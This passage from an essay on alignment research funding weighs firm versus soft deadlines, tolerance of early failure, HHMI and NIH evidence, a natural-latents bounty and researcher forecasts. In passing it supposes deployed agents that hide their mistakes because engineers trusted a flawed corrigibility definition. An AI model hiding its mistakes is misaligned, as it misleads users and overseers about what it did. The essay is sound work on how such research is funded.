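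For example, suppose each breakthrough takes a year on average, a year of work costs 1 unit, the finished project is worth 10, and the researcher gets half the value of any money they divert. The soft deadline then falls after about 2.9 years. A report of progress brings a firm deadline 16 months later. Without a report, there is a 53% chance that the funder ends the project within the first year of probation. A researcher with no progress gains nothing by lying, because 16 months of diverted money is worth exactly as much to them as honest work on probation. A researcher who has made the breakthrough would much rather have the firm deadline than risk a random end.

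The soft deadline depends on how tempting it is to divert the money. If the researcher gets only a tenth of the value of diverted money, the soft deadline moves to five years, while the 16 months and the risk on probation stay the same. Green and Taylor also find that the funder does better if reporting progress takes the researcher a little effort, because that discourages false claims more than true ones.

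So a deadline should be firm when the funder can check the required result. Otherwise, the funder may extend the deadline after a report of progress, but only by setting a final date. In the first history, the funder could have let the team report in June 2028 that it was one repair away from a definition and accept a final deadline in October 2029 with no further appeal, which the team would have met.

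Several of the model's assumptions fail for a theory of corrigibility. In the model, both sides know from the start that the project is good, so the funder stops only to keep the researcher honest. An alignment funder mainly wants to know whether the agenda is sound. The model also assumes that everyone recognises the final success and the researcher recognises the first breakthrough. In the second history, the team would have sincerely reported progress in 2028, so a contract that rewards honesty would not have helped.

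The random ending is hard to carry out too, because few foundations would be willing to end three people's jobs by lottery. Green and Taylor suggest that the funder could draw the date in advance and keep it secret, but the funder would still have to stop the project when that date came. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks, and find that a sponsor who can't commit to a random ending gives the contractor more time instead.

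Other models do not assume that the project is good. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes how venture capitalists pay for an early stage, such as a prototype, to learn cheaply about a project's quality while they can still stop. The hidden examples in the invented rule are meant to serve the same purpose.

### What patience buys

A threat to stop also changes what people choose to work on. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models someone who works for two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. Trying the new method first, and switching to the familiar one if it fails, gives 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes on average. Using the familiar method twice gives 1. Now suppose the funder dismisses anyone who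 fails in the first period. The new method then gives 0.70 successes on average and the familiar one 0.75, so the threat of dismissal makes the familiar method the better choice.

Manso concludes that a funder who wants new ideas should tolerate early failure, reward success late, commit to this in advance and give prompt feedback. But the threat of dismissal also stops people from doing nothing, so whether it helps depends on what they would do without it. The funder should dismiss people sooner than their prospects alone would justify if the main temptation is idleness, and later if it is familiar work. In theoretical alignment, familiar work seems the greater temptation, because a theorist under pressure can nearly always prove another lemma about an existing definition.

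The best field evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction, and pays for two more years if it drops them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is much less forgiving at renewal.

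The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH grants. Because the scientists weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, Azoulay and colleagues dropped those with no good match in the other group, leaving 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

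Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The appointed scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, so a review at three years would have shown no benefit.

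The institute was patient, but it still dropped 15.5% of the scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's recent output made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second.

These numbers can't be applied to alignment theory. Howard Hughes chose people who had already made important discoveries and gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. It may also have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Most importantly, a biologist's experiment can fail within months, so these scientists could drop a bad idea years before any reviewer asked about it, but corrigibility theorists would get no such signal.

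Putting a lenient review before a strict one may transfer better. If the invented rule ignored a miss at the first date and enforced only the two later dates, its false-kill rate would fall from 34% to 25%, and the share of unsound agendas that passed would rise only from 4% to 5%. But nearly all the unsound agendas would then run for at least three years, whereas the original rule ends 74% of them after eighteen months.

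### Softer rules

A funder could also review an agenda that misses a date instead of closing it automatically. This helps only if the reviewers can tell slow work from hopeless work. Suppose a panel saves 60% of the sound agendas that miss a date and 40% of the unsound ones, and leaves those it saves alone afterwards. The false-kill rate falls from 34% to 13%, but 42% of unsound agendas now survive. The 2016 reviews of MIRI give little reason to expect a much more accurate panel. A clear advantage of a review is that the panel can notice a badly written condition. In the third history, it could have read the new question and decided whether it was better than the old one.

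As a compromise, a funder could taper funding after a missed date, paying for one researcher instead of three. The breakthrough model doesn't justify this, because a third of the effort costs a third as much and has a third of the chance of success, so if three researchers aren't worth their cost, one isn't either. There are still reasons to taper. The first researcher may achieve more than the third, somebody has to write up the notes, and one person who remembers the work can restart it quickly if better tools arrive. A taper also makes it easier for the funder to act, since a cut is less painful to announce than a closure.

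The funder could instead give theory a fixed share of its budget, say 10%, and let research agendas compete for it. This limits how much the funder can lose and avoids a yearly argument about the whole field. But it never stops the funding of theory, because one agenda will win even if all of them are unsound.

A bounty pays only for results, and a real example shows how poorly a fixed date can suit a theorem. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof about natural latents, which their work defines in two ways. Under the strict definition, anybody who sees either of two observations can work out the latent almost exactly. Under the looser one, the two observations only have to give nearly the same information about the latent, which may contain noise that neither reveals. They conjectured that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one exists too, with errors not much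 larger.

Nobody had claimed the bounty after four months, most of which Wentworth and Lorell had spent on the problem themselves. They then announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, closed the bounty, and said they expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on the result. Two outsiders, Alfred and Jeremy, read the proof closely and report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. They spent months trying to prove the conjecture another way and failed, although in every case they tested, the strict errors were less than twice the loose ones.

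In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a valid proof that the strict errors are at most 1,771 times the loose ones. The proof assistant Lean accepted it. Within weeks, other people had used AI to lower that bound to 96. The true figure is probably close to 2.

If Wentworth and Lorell's funding had depended on proving this by the end of 2025, they would have passed in August, then failed once the flaw came out. The valid proof would have come about seven months too late. A rule that accepted only machine-checked proofs would have prevented the mistaken pass, but it would still have ended the funding before the valid proof. The bounty carried neither risk because it had no deadline and could not end a project, but for the same reasons it could not serve as a stopping rule. The $500 didn't fund the work, though; a British government agency paid for Alfred's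 share.

### Who pays for each mistake

If a stopping rule ends research that would have succeeded, the researchers lose their jobs and can no longer make much use of a rare skill. The larger loss falls on people whom the finished theory would have made safer, and they will never know about it. The funder has almost no visible loss, because nobody can show what the team would have found.

A missed kill wastes the funder's money, deprives rejected applicants of their chance, and takes up years that the researchers could have spent on something useful. If engineers trust the faulty definition in the second history, it also harms the people who use their systems, because they will rely on agents that hide mistakes.

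Researchers feel it most when a rule stops work that should have continued, while funders notice most when a rule fails to stop work that should have ended. Each side will therefore tend to write a rule that guards against the mistake that matters most to it, which is a good reason to agree on the rule before either side knows how the work is going.

### The case for unwritten judgement

Many researchers would object to any stopping rule because it is written before the work begins, when people know less about the problem. Someone who has worked on the problem for two years knows things that no rule could spell out, such as which failures were near misses and which obstacles keep coming back in a different form.

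The history of the bounty supports this. In January 2026 Alfred and Jeremy had no proof and no good leads, and their project would have failed any outside test. They still thought the conjecture was true and said it felt "tantalizingly within reach". They guessed that an automated prover might settle it in the next year or two, and it was settled in seven months.

Azoulay and colleagues describe the more famous case of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist who asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers thought that one of them, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it instead. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

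Stories like this leave out the scientists who ignored the same advice and were wrong. Judgement is also weakest when a funder needs it, because people who have put years into a project find it hard to ignore what they have already spent. Staw found that bad news tends to make them spend more. Soares felt less confused every week in the year before he gave up on MIRI's programming projects. Outsiders can be misled too. One reader had worried that natural latents were leading into impassable mathematics, but took the August 2025 proof, which turned out to be wrong, as a sign that deeper progress was possible after all.

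Capecchi's case suggests that a funder can leave the direction of the work entirely to the researchers' judgement and still hold them to a deadline. He chose what to work on against all advice, but he later wrote that the NIH would have stopped paying if he had had no strong data when the grant came up for renewal.

The funder can also ask the researchers to record their judgement as forecasts. Every six months, each member of the corrigibility team could privately write down the probability of meeting the next condition on time, and the judges could keep the figures. These forecasts should reflect what the researchers know that the rule leaves out. If someone gives an 80% chance to each of five conditions and the team meets only one, that person has been overconfident, because accurate forecasts would turn out this badly less than 1% of the time. The funder should then give little weight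 to their sixth forecast. If someone's forecasts have proved accurate, the funder should listen when they say that the rule is about to end the wrong project.
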